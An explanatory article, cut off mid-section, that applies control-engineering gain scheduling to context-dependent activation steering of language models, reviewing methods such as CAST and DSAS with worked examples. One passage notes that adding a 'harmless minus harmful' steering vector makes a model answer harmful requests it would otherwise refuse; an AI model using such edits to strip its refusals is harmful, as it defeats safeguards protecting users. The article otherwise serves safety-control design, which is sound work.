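# Gain scheduling and context-dependent activation steering: designing, stabilising and testing a steering schedule

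## Activation steering and gain scheduling: the basic ideas

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The model needs no retraining, and its operator can switch the edit on or off at any token. Gain scheduling is a method from control engineering for machines that respond differently under different conditions. Engineers design a simple controller for each condition and use a measured quantity to choose which one applies.

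A steering edit that works in one conversation can be too weak or too strong in another, so some recent steering methods vary the edit with the context. Anyone who builds such a method as a safety control is in effect building a schedule. Control engineers have built schedules since about the 1960s, mostly for aircraft and industrial plants, and their practices are a useful starting point even where a language model differs from those systems.

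### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation in one layer. A self-attention step collects information from the vectors of other tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately and adds the result to that vector. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

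An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. It has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models also have more layers; Llama 3.3 70B has 80.

After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A 200-token answer therefore takes roughly 200 passes through the layers. An edit to one activation can spread in several ways. Later layers build on the edited vector, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. The edit may also change which token the model picks, and that token becomes part of the input for every later pass.

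### Finding a steering vector and adding it

Steering relies on the hypothesis that many features of text, such as toxicity or a tendency to refuse, correspond to directions among the activations. The usual way to find a direction is to collect two sets of examples that differ in the feature of interest, run the model on both, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer, and subtract:

v = (average activation with the feature) − (average activation without it)

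Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two examples with the feature give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two examples without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is the first average minus the second, (3, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the second number has the same average in both sets, even though it varies within each.

Steering then adds a multiple of v to the activation h during generation:

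new h = h + strength × v

With a strength of 0.5, the activation (2, 7) becomes (3.5, 7). A negative strength moves the activation away from the feature. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the steering vector is the average activation for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. Adding it makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Researchers have other ways to get a direction. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of features, many of them interpretable. They compare 200 texts that show the target behaviour with 200 neutral ones, take the ten features that differ most, and combine their directions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, and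 subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average when the model behaved as usual. An activation's position along this direction measures how far the model is acting as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be.

The strength has no natural unit. To reduce toxicity, Eshraghi and colleagues looked for the strongest push that left the text fluent. With vectors of length 1, they used a strength of −35 on Gemma 2 2B and −4 on Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues scale their vectors to the typical size of an activation at the chosen layer, which makes strengths easier to compare.

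The simplest method is to try several steering strengths, keep the best one and apply it at every token. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead trains a component that computes the strength from the context, because a fixed strength is often unreliable.

A direction can also be used to measure an activation. Multiplying the activation and a unit-length direction number by number, then adding up the products, gives the activation's projection, which is how far it lies along that direction. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that this takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run the model for one token. The projection can therefore be measured at every token, which makes feedback possible.

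### Feedback, as in cruise control

Cruise control, which Chrysler first sold on its 1958 Imperial, is a convenient everyday controller. In the description given in Caltech's *Cruise control*, it senses the car's speed, compares that speed with the one that the driver chose, and speeds the car up or slows it down accordingly. The car is the plant, meaning the system under control. The chosen speed is the setpoint, and the difference between the setpoint and the measured speed is the error. The simplest rule makes the extra throttle proportional to the error:

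extra throttle = gain × (setpoint − speed)

The gain determines how strongly the controller responds to a given error. A driver who holds the pedal in one position runs the car in open loop, because the throttle does not depend on the speed. Cruise control closes the loop by adjusting the throttle according to the speed, which the throttle in turn affects.

Feedback is useful in cruise control because the slope of the road changes. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, identify these changes as the main disturbance that a cruise controller must overcome. The proportional rule leaves the car a little slow throughout a long climb, because it supplies extra throttle only while there is an error. Engineers therefore add an integral term, which accumulates past errors and keeps adding throttle until the error disappears. In Caltech's simulation, a controller with both terms is tested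 on cars whose masses differ by a factor of three, and each car reaches the chosen speed in about five seconds.

Too high a gain makes the controller overcorrect. Suppose it reads the speed once a second and finds the car 2 km/h too slow. It opens the throttle so far that the next reading is 3 km/h too fast, then cuts it so hard that the car ends up 4.5 km/h too slow. Each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the swings grow. A loop that behaves this way is unstable. In a stable loop, the effect of a bump dies away or at least stays within bounds.

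Whether a gain produces a sluggish or jumpy response depends on the plant as much as on the controller. A car responds more strongly to the throttle in low gear than in high gear, so a gain that feels sluggish in high gear may be jumpy in low gear.

### From autopilots to gain scheduling

Aircraft have a severe form of the gear problem. A given movement of the tail surfaces turns the nose much harder in fast, dense air than in slow or thin air. By the early 1950s engineers were designing autopilots for aircraft that flew at such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that no constant gain would work for all of them. One line of research was adaptive control, in which the controller learns the aircraft's current behaviour from its responses in flight. Gain scheduling is simpler, because engineers work out the gains beforehand for various flight conditions and the autopilot looks them up from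 its readings of speed and altitude.

Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* dates much of the classical theory to the 1960s. *Research on gain scheduling* (2000) lists car engines as well as aircraft among the early applications. Chemical plants have a similar problem with valves whose flow is not proportional to their opening. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Gain Scheduling* gives a simulated example in which a valve loop with one fixed gain is too slow at some operating points and unstable at others.

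Gain scheduling is attractive because it turns one hard problem into several easier ones. Engineers understand linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the response, far better than nonlinear ones. Leith and Leithead add that safety certification rules often assume linear methods, and that developing new rules for a nonlinear design could be prohibitively expensive.

Leith and Leithead describe the classical procedure in detail, and Bernhardsson and Åström give a shorter version that ends with a performance check. Combined, the two accounts have six steps.

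1. Choose the scheduling variable, the measured quantity that will select the controller. It has to reflect changes in how the plant responds. Bernhardsson and Åström's examples include Mach number and dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air) for aircraft, and production rate for a factory. The choice usually rests on physical insight.
2. Pick the design points. Classically these are equilibria, conditions in which the plant can remain indefinitely, such as level flight at a given speed and altitude. Bernhardsson and Åström's flight example has four, spread over a chart of altitude against Mach number.
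3. Approximate the plant near each design point by a linear model, and design a linear controller for that model. The engineer treats the scheduling variable as a constant here, an assumption that becomes risky when the variable moves quickly.
4. Interpolate, so that the controller also has settings between the design points. Leith and Leithead find that most practitioners do this in a fairly ad hoc way, often by drawing straight lines between the coefficients of neighbouring controllers. If the behaviour in between is poor, they add design points.
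5. Implement the schedule by putting the live measurement where the constant used to be. This is less of a formality than it sounds. In Leith and Leithead's own work on wind turbines, a poor choice of implementation could wipe out the whole benefit of scheduling.
6. Test the complete system, usually in simulation, and go back to an earlier step if the results disappoint. Some methods guarantee performance mathematically, but Bernhardsson and Åström describe them as usually conservative.

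A real schedule can vary several gains at once, as in Bernhardsson and Åström's diagram of a controller for an aircraft's pitch, the up-and-down angle of its nose. One of these gains depends on both airspeed and height, with a separate curve for each.

### The same terms in a steered model

| Control engineering | In a car or aircraft | In a steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The vehicle | The language model |
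| State | Speed, height, attitude | The activations |
| Control input | Throttle, tail surfaces | Steering strength, applied along the steering vector |
| Measured output | Speed reading | A score computed from the activation, such as its projection on a direction |
| Setpoint | The chosen speed | The score that the designer wants the model to hold |
| Disturbance | Hills, gusts | The pull of the prompt and the conversation |
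| Gain | Extra throttle per km/h of error | Extra strength per unit of error in the score |
| Scheduling variable | Mach number, airspeed | The scheduling signal, for example a projection or a classifier's output |
| Design point | Level flight at one speed and altitude | A representative context |
| Operating region | Part of the flight envelope | A regime: contexts in which the model responds to steering in much the same way |
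| Gain schedule | Curves of gain against airspeed | A gate, which turns the scheduling signal into a strength |
| Open loop | Pedal held in one position | Strength fixed in advance |
| Closed loop | Cruise control | Strength computed from the current activations |

The gate is the loosest match in the table. A classical schedule sets a gain, which then acts on an error. Many gates set the steering strength directly, either on/off or on a graded scale, without using an error. They therefore schedule the control input itself rather than the controller that computes it.

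Researchers also disagree about the last two rows. Nguyen and colleagues treat ordinary fixed steering as a proportional controller, with the steering vector as the error. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) classifies most existing methods as open-loop. The disagreement is about which error counts. Nguyen and colleagues use an average over training prompts, which the designer computes before anyone uses the model. Fixed steering doesn't measure or correct any error during a conversation, so "open loop" is the more informative label for a reviewer who wants to know whether the controller can detect that it is failing.

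### Two differences from an aircraft

An aircraft controller runs in ordinary time, but a controller for a language model can treat either layers or tokens as time steps. Nguyen and colleagues use layers, so the activation at layer 10 is the state at step 10, and the controller corrects the activation layer by layer. Eshraghi and colleagues work at one layer and use tokens, so a measurement at one token affects the steering of that token and later ones.

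Whether time is counted in layers or tokens changes what a claim about stability means. A controller that works across layers has a few dozen steps in which to settle, and the plant changes at each step because every layer is a different function. To show how errors settle over many layers, Nguyen and colleagues built a randomly initialised model with 150 layers, alongside a test on a normal trained model. A controller that works across tokens can run for thousands of steps, with the same network reading a growing text at each one. A proof of stability across layers does not rule out a slow drift or a growing oscillation across the tokens of a long answer.

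The other difference is that nobody can derive the plant from physics. The equation for cruise control comes from a balance of forces, in which mass times acceleration equals the engine's push minus gravity, rolling friction and air drag. Each term has a physical meaning, so an engineer can predict the effect of a trailer before hitching one up. A language model's equations are fully known in one sense, since its owner has every weight. But they come from training, and nobody can tell from them how a distressed user will change the model's response to steering, so the designer has to find out by experiment.

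Local approximations are still available. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* reports that, in several model families and sizes, a linear model describes the step from one layer to the next well, as long as the activations stay close to the point where the researchers computed it. The method obtains these linear models from Jacobians, tables of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, and passes them to the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that trades tracking error against control effort. This helps with the third step of the classical procedure, at least in layer time. It helps little with the first two, because a linear model that is accurate near one activation does not show which contexts belong together or which signal would separate them.

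### A running example

A small model of a steered conversation makes these ideas concrete. Let s be an alignment score, which the designer reads from the activation at every token. A score of 0 is the target, and a negative score means that the model has drifted away from the wanted behaviour. The score changes from one token to the next according to

next s = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × b + g × strength

The factor 0.8 is the persistence, the share of the present score that carries over to the next token. The number b is the value the score would settle at without steering, so it represents the influence of the context. The number g is the model's responsiveness, or how much one unit of strength changes the next score.

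Context A is ordinary help, such as a question about a spreadsheet, with b = 0 and g = 0.2. Context B is an emotional role-play, with b = −2 and g = 0.1, so it pulls the model away from the target, and steering has half as much effect as in context A.

If the strength stays constant, the score settles at b + 5 × g × strength, where the next value equals the present one. That is equal to the strength in context A and to −2 plus half the strength in context B, so holding the target takes a strength of 0 in context A and 4 in context B. Using 4 everywhere would push the spreadsheet conversation (context A) to a score of 4, and using 0 everywhere would leave the role-play (context B) at −2. Using 2 everywhere would miss the target by 2 in context A and by 1 in context B.

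The score takes time to settle. If a conversation moves from context A to context B with s at 0 and no steering, the next scores are −0.4, −0.72 and −0.98, so about half of the eventual drift happens within three tokens.

The numbers in the example are invented, but its first-order form, in which the next score depends only on the current score and inputs, follows recent work on token-level steering. Eshraghi and colleagues assume an equation of this form to analyse their controller. They measure the score as a projection in standard deviations from its typical value, so a score of −2 would be two standard deviations below that value. Their equation also includes a random term, and its input is an on/off decision at a fixed strength, whereas the example allows any strength. They call g the "steering gain", although it describes the plant, not the controller.

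Lu and colleagues observed a similar difference between contexts. They ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three models, 100 for each kind of subject. The models drifted only slightly from their usual assistant behaviour when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

Lu and colleagues also found that a model's position in its next reply depended mainly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. The factor of 0.8 in the example is therefore most plausible from token to token within a single reply. When a new message arrives, b itself can change abruptly.

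## Deciding whether steering needs a schedule

A schedule needs a signal that distinguishes contexts, a correction for each regime and a rule for moving between regimes. Each of these parts can fail, and a reviewer has to test them all together. Before building a schedule, a designer should measure how much the model's response to steering varies across contexts.

In the running example, the response to steering varies a great deal between contexts. A strength of 4 corrects the emotional role-play (context B), but it pushes the spreadsheet conversation (context A) twice as far from the target as the role-play was before steering. A real model's response may vary more or less than this.

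### Measuring the response

The designer needs at least two numbers for each context: the score without steering, and the change in the score per unit of strength. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, obtain the second number by nudging the activation a small amount ε in each direction and comparing the results:

response = (average score at +ε − average score at −ε) / (2 × ε)

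Nudging both ways cancels out the starting score. In the running example, with ε = 1, context A settles at 1 and −1, so its response is 1. Context B settles at −1.5 and −2.5, so its response is 0.5. The strength required in each context is the distance to the target divided by the response, which is 0 for A and 2/0.5 = 4 for B.

Nettasinghe and Joseph measured this response at every layer of GPT-2 Large on text-classification tasks such as sentiment and toxicity. The most responsive layer differed across tasks, so a designer can't assume that one layer suits every behaviour. Their published curves average over many prompts, which hides any variation between contexts that would justify a schedule. A designer should measure each context separately, using several prompts for each, to distinguish differences between contexts from noise.

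Testing only small steering strengths also does not show how far steering can change the behaviour. Two contexts can respond equally to weak steering but differ in the largest effect that strong steering can produce. The subtitle of *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses pharmacological terms to say that one gain ratio does not identify potency and efficacy. The designer therefore has to test larger strengths too, and record where the behaviour appears and where the text becomes incoherent.

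Comparing steering vectors with controls is also useful. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses other vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels. If a shuffled-label vector moves the score just as much, the model is reacting to the push itself, and the measured response has little to do with the behaviour.

### How reliable a fixed vector is

Early experiments with steering vectors, in 2023 and 2024, mostly reported average effects, which looked good. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effect varied widely from input to input and sometimes reversed. Later research has tried to explain why.

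In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's 2023 model, on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector from 250 questions and tried it on 500 others. They measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not.

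They also computed vectors using seven prompt formats, which combined a filled-in answer, an instruction and five worked examples in different ways. All seven formats produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering shifted 29% to 43% of the questions in the wrong direction, depending on the format. Across behaviours, the share ranged from 3% for the most reliable to 50% for the least reliable.

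A shift in the wrong direction can be too small to change the answer, and multiple-choice questions are very different from open conversation. The reversals still matter for a schedule, because making the push larger or smaller doesn't help when it goes in the wrong direction. If g in context B were −0.1 instead of 0.1, a strength of 4 would take the score from −2 to −4.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is agreement: if the difference between the "with" and "without" activations points in much the same direction for every question, the average of those differences works well. The other is separation along the steering direction, which they measure with the discriminability index:

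d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ falls to 1 and they overlap heavily.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), examines the same model and datasets in more detail, so it is not independent confirmation. It shows that the link between separation and reliability also holds when the direction comes from two standard classifiers. Braun concludes that a fixed shift along one direction is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) extends the result on separation to several model families.

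Both properties take little compute to measure, since neither requires generating steered text. If agreement and separation are poor, the designer should look for a better direction or a different method, because a schedule would only vary the strength of a bad vector.

Even a good steering vector can fail if its strength is wrong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million steered answers with three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths. Another model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer is incoherent). The success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and how the vector was computed.

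The range of strengths that worked, between understeering and oversteering, was much wider for some concepts than for others. It also varied between prompts, but less, which is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants to control a single behaviour with a single strength. However, the 50 prompts were short everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the designer of a safety control is more worried about long or emotional conversations.

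### Why the best strength depends on the context

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers a theory of why a good strength in one context can be a bad one in another. It analyses a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Each token z has log-odds M(z), defined as the token's average log-probability over contexts that show the target concept minus its average over contexts that do not. Tokens that the concept makes more likely have higher log-odds.

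In this model, steering with a given strength multiplies each token's probability by a factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

steered probability of z ∝ original probability of z × e^(strength × M(z))

A token becomes more likely as long as its log-odds exceed the average weighted by the current steered probabilities. Steering also raises that average, so most tokens peak and then decline as probability shifts to tokens with still higher log-odds.

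Suppose a designer steers towards cheerfulness, and the next word can only be "delighted", "glad" or "fine", with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0. If their probabilities before steering are 10%, 30% and 60%, the probability of "glad" peaks at a steering strength of 0.9. In a second context, where they are 1%, 9% and 90%, it peaks at 2.25 with the same vector, and a strength of 0.9 still leaves "fine" with a probability of 76%.

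Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive how much steering harms a model's prediction of ordinary text, measured by the increase in cross-entropy. At small strengths, this increase grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. At very large strengths, a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt.

The theory assumes that each context contains only one concept and that each concept has a separate set of tokens, neither of which is true of real text. The predicted shapes still appeared in tests on eleven models, with some exceptions. In some of these exceptions, punctuation dominated the output before the concept did.

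Under the square law, a little unnecessary steering in context A does almost no harm, which favours a single modest strength. A lot of unnecessary steering does a lot of harm, even if the alignment score looks fine. The theory does not predict how much the best strength varies across a particular product's conversations, so a designer can't use it to tell which case applies.

### The case for a single controller

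The best evidence against scheduling comes from *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, which compares how the layers of a model respond under different prompts. The comparison uses Jacobians, the tables of how each output responds to each input. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, one might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
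| Output 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Raising input 1 by 0.01 raises output 1 by 0.02, but raising input 2 by the same amount raises output 2 by only 0.001. The layer therefore responds to small changes mostly along output 1, its dominant direction. In Gemma 2 2B, each Jacobian has 2,304 rows and columns. If the Jacobian were the same for every prompt, a linear controller designed for one prompt would suit them all.

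The researchers computed 50 Jacobians at each layer, from different prompts, and scored the similarity of every pair. They first split each Jacobian into input directions, output directions and stretch factors, which describe how much the layer amplifies a change on its way from input to output. They then kept only the output directions with the largest stretch factors. With those directions in a matrix U and their stretch factors in a matrix Σ, the score for Jacobians 1 and 2 is

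similarity = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ(U₂Σ₂)‖ / (‖Σ₁‖ × ‖Σ₂‖)

The numerator measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, giving more weight to strongly amplified ones. It uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's stretch factors. The denominator uses the ordinary root-sum-of-squares norm and equals the overlap that perfectly aligned Jacobians would have, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. On this basis, the researchers computed one set of controller gains and reused it for every prompt. The resulting controller cut toxic completions on Gemma 2 2B from 4.2% to 0.2%. With Japanese and adversarial prompts, the theoretical limit on its error became looser, but the actual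 error stayed stable.

These working results are better evidence than the similarity scores, because layers with similar dominant directions can still behave differently. If the 2 in the table above were −2, the layer would respond to input 1 in the opposite direction, but the score comparing the two versions would be a perfect 1 because the formula ignores signs. The formula also ignores input directions, so two layers can score 1 even if one responds to a steering vector and the other barely responds.

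Halving every number in a Jacobian also leaves the score unchanged, so contexts A and B could score 1 even though A is twice as responsive. Jacobians don't capture b, the pull of the context, either, which is the other reason A and B need different strengths. Small differences also compound across layers. If one context amplified a change by 3% more at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, the total difference would be roughly a factor of two.

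The weaker similarity in the middle layers is awkward for a single controller because many steering methods intervene there, including the one that Braun and colleagues tested. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes earlier work in which edits to a standard transformer were most powerful in a band of middle layers.

A designer who has the Jacobians can make a more direct comparison by passing the steering vector through each prompt's Jacobians, layer by layer, and calculating how much the score changes. This estimates the sign and size of the response per unit of steering strength.

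### When one controller is enough

The rule in control engineering is to schedule only when the plant varies too much for one robust controller, meaning a single controller that works acceptably over the whole expected range of conditions. Caltech's cruise control worked acceptably with one controller for both light and heavy cars, but Bernhardsson and Åström's valve loop did not with one fixed gain.

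To apply the rule, the designer decides how large a miss is acceptable and then tries the simplest designs first. In the running example, the best fixed strength is 1.33, which leaves context A at 1.33 and context B at −1.33. Any other fixed strength makes one of the two worse.

Feedback does better. Let the strength be −gain × s, so that the push grows as the score falls below 0. The equation of the running example becomes

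next s = (0.8 − g × gain) × s + 0.2 × b

This loop is stable if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, and the score settles at 0.2 × b / (0.2 + g × gain). With a gain of 4, the score settles at 0 in context A and −0.67 in context B. Raising the gain would move the score in B closer to 0, but context A is more responsive and would become unstable first.

| Largest acceptable miss | Simplest design that achieves it |
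|---|---|
| 1.5 | One fixed strength of 1.33 |
| 0.7 | One feedback gain of 4 |
| 0.25 | No single gain: B needs at least 14, and A no longer settles at 9 or above |

A schedule may be unnecessary even in the last row's case. An integral term, like the one in cruise control, might remove the remaining error with a single set of gains, so the designer should try it first.

Reversed responses are harder to handle with one controller. If g is −0.1 and the gain is 4, the number in brackets is 1.2, so any error grows by 20% per token. No single gain can help both in contexts where steering works and in contexts where it has the opposite effect. If the measurements show reliable reversals in some contexts, the designer needs to leave those contexts unsteered or find another vector for them.

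### Choosing regimes and design points

Topics such as coding, health and relationships are a good way to find test conversations. Lu and colleagues, for example, saw much more drift in therapy-like conversations than in coding. But topics may be a poor way to divide contexts, because conversations on the same topic may need different corrections, and one correction may work for several topics.

Suppose the running example has a context C, in which a bereaved user asks for advice, with b = −1.5 and g = 0.3. By topic it seems to belong with the emotional role-play. Now suppose that the designer accepts a miss of up to 1 and works out which fixed strengths are good enough in each context:

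| Context | Settled score | Acceptable strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A: spreadsheet help | strength | −1 to 1 |
| B: emotional role-play | −2 + 0.5 × strength | 2 to 6 |
| C: advice after a bereavement | −1.5 + 1.5 × strength | 0.33 to 1.67 |

Any steering strength from 0.33 to 1 works for both context C and the spreadsheet conversation (A), but no single strength works for both C and the role-play (B). A and C therefore form one regime and B another. C's pull is strong, but the model responds to steering so readily in that context that a low strength is enough.

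The same method works for any number of contexts. The designer sorts them by the upper end of their acceptable range and takes the lowest upper end as the first strength. Every context whose range includes that strength goes into the first regime, and the designer repeats the process with those that remain. This produces the fewest regimes when each regime uses a fixed strength. Within each regime, the designer can move the strength towards the middle of the shared range to leave some room for error. With a real model, the ranges must also exclude strengths that damage the text.

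*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also groups prompts by measurement, but only prompts on which steering failed. It describes each prompt by five numbers taken from the model's activations, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into four types of failure. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompts' activations pointed away from the steering direction. In another 10% to 27%, the model was highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering had almost no useful effect. These two types need different remedies, and a list of topics would not have separated them. The clusters were only moderately distinct, though, so some contexts will probably fall between regimes.

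Trying many strengths in many contexts takes a lot of compute. Fan and colleagues reduce this by predicting from the first six tokens whether an answer will be understeered, successful or oversteered. Their predictor scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts it had not seen. That is good enough to rule out clearly unsuitable strengths early, but the designer should generate full answers for the strengths that remain.

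Each regime needs at least one design point, and a typical context is a natural choice. The designer should also test the regime's extremes, which are the most and least responsive contexts and those with the strongest pull. The test contexts must be separate from those used to compute the vector and tune the strength, so Nettasinghe and Joseph keep three separate sets of prompts.

A new design point is worth adding when a test context misses the target by more than the acceptable amount and the miss recurs with fresh prompts. If a small adjustment to the existing correction fixes the new context without spoiling the others, the regime can stay as it is. Otherwise it has to split. Splitting takes a lot of data if each regime gets its own vector, because Braun found that most behaviours needed about 150 pairs of examples before the vector stabilised. Splitting is pointless if no signal distinguishes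 the two halves while the model is running, since they would have to share a correction anyway.

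## Choosing the signal that sets the steering

The alignment score s in the running example is a poor scheduling signal, even though the designer already measures it at every token. When steering works, the score is 0 in every context, so the same reading would have to produce a strength of 0 in the spreadsheet conversation (context A) and 4 in the emotional role-play (context B). The score can serve as the error in a feedback loop, but the designer needs another signal to identify the context.

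### What control engineers look for

In *Appropriate Realisation of MIMO Gain-Scheduled Controllers*, Leith and Leithead describe the traditional scheduling variable as an external measurement that varies slowly and captures the plant's nonlinear behaviour. Engineers must also be able to measure it reliably.

Dynamic pressure tracks how an aircraft's response changes, because the force on a tail surface grows with it. A detector of emotional content might not track how a language model's response to steering changes. It would probably give high readings for both the role-play (context B) and the request for advice after a bereavement (context C), but B needs a strength of 4 and C needs only 1. The designer can check a candidate signal against the strengths measured in the test contexts. If two contexts give the same reading but have no acceptable strength in common, the signal is inadequate.

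"Schedule on a slow variable" is a common rule of thumb, and Shamma and Athans (1992), in *Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies*, trace it to fundamental control concepts. A variable is slow if it changes little in the time the loop takes to settle. In the running example, 80% of an error carries over to the next token, so about a tenth remains after ten tokens. A signal that stays constant for a 200-token reply is therefore slow enough, while one that jumps at every token is too fast.

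External measurements are preferred because of feedback. *Gain Scheduling: A Short Review* (Boufrioua and Boukhezzar, 2022) distinguishes exogenous signals, which come from outside the system, from endogenous signals, which depend on the system's state. An autopilot can change airspeed by raising the nose, so airspeed is not fully external, but it is still usable because it changes much more slowly than the nose angle. In a language model, every activation is part of the system's state, and only the user's text comes from outside.

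### Reading the prompt once

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced conditional steering. Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their method, CAST, therefore uses a second direction, the condition vector c, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It adds the refusal vector v only if the activation h passes a test:

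new h = h + f × strength × v

f = 1 if similarity(h, projection of h on c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and θ is a threshold. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if h is (−3, 4), so this formula measures how closely an activation lines up with c but ignores whether it points along c or against it. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection.

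Calibrating the gate means searching for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. Useful thresholds for that model lay between 0 and 0.1, but for detecting harmful prompts in another model, Zephyr, the best thresholds lay between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer therefore has to recalibrate the gate whenever the model changes.

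Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The results for Hermes 2 Pro show the benefit of the gate:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19% | 1% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 98% | 92% |
| CAST | 83% | 2% |

Across the seven models, CAST refused 70% to 91% of the harmful prompts and 2% to 7% of the harmless ones. The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so differences in style may explain some of the gate's accuracy. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues rewrote the same ordinary prompts to fit five sensitive categories. Making a model refuse everything outside one category worked better when the allowed category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech is less similar to the other categories. Similar regimes will likewise be harder to separate.

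CAST tests the activation only once, when the model reads the prompt. If the prompt passes the test, the refusal vector applies to every token of the reply. The signal therefore stays fixed during a reply, which suits gain scheduling's preference for a slow signal, and steering cannot alter it within that reply. In a longer conversation, the next prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so steering can influence the signal from one turn to the next.

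Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, which also supports taking one reading per message. The disadvantage is that the signal isn't read again if a reply begins harmlessly and drifts halfway through.

### Reading every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a graded gate that responds to each token. Their method, DSAS, can be added to most existing steering methods:

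gate = σ(w · h + offset)

new h = (1 − gate) × h + gate × (steered h)

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a standard classifier separately for each layer to get the vector w and the offset. For steering that adds a vector, the second line simplifies to h + gate × strength × v.

To reduce toxicity, the classifiers were trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. The individual tokens had no labels, so the activations were averaged over each sentence. The gate, however, has to classify single tokens, whose activations vary more than the averages. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens classified as toxic and non-toxic ones was 2.84 times the distance between the toxic and neutral sentence averages. A strength that suits fixed steering may therefore be too weak with the gate.

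Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at the strongest setting that raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5% and lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by at most 3%. The steering vector in these results is the usual difference between two averages.

| Toxicity | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.4% | 18.5% |
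| Fixed steering | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| Fixed steering with the DSAS gate | 9.8% | 3.5% |

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* reports less favourable results for DSAS. On 11 tasks and four models, average accuracy with the DSAS gate was between 4.7 points lower and 2.6 points higher than with fixed steering. The paper offers two explanations. First, DSAS multiplies every gate by the same overall strength, although activations are larger in some layers than in others. Second, its classifiers learn to detect when steering is needed, not what amount of steering works.

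The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. DSAS is meant to avoid unnecessary steering, and its own tests include ordinary text that should not be steered. In the 11-task comparison, every prompt needed steering, so a gate that switches steering off could not help much. Designers can expect DSAS to reduce side effects, but not to correct a poorly chosen strength.

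### Learning the strength from examples

The paper's own method, CLAS, computes a separate strength for every layer and token:

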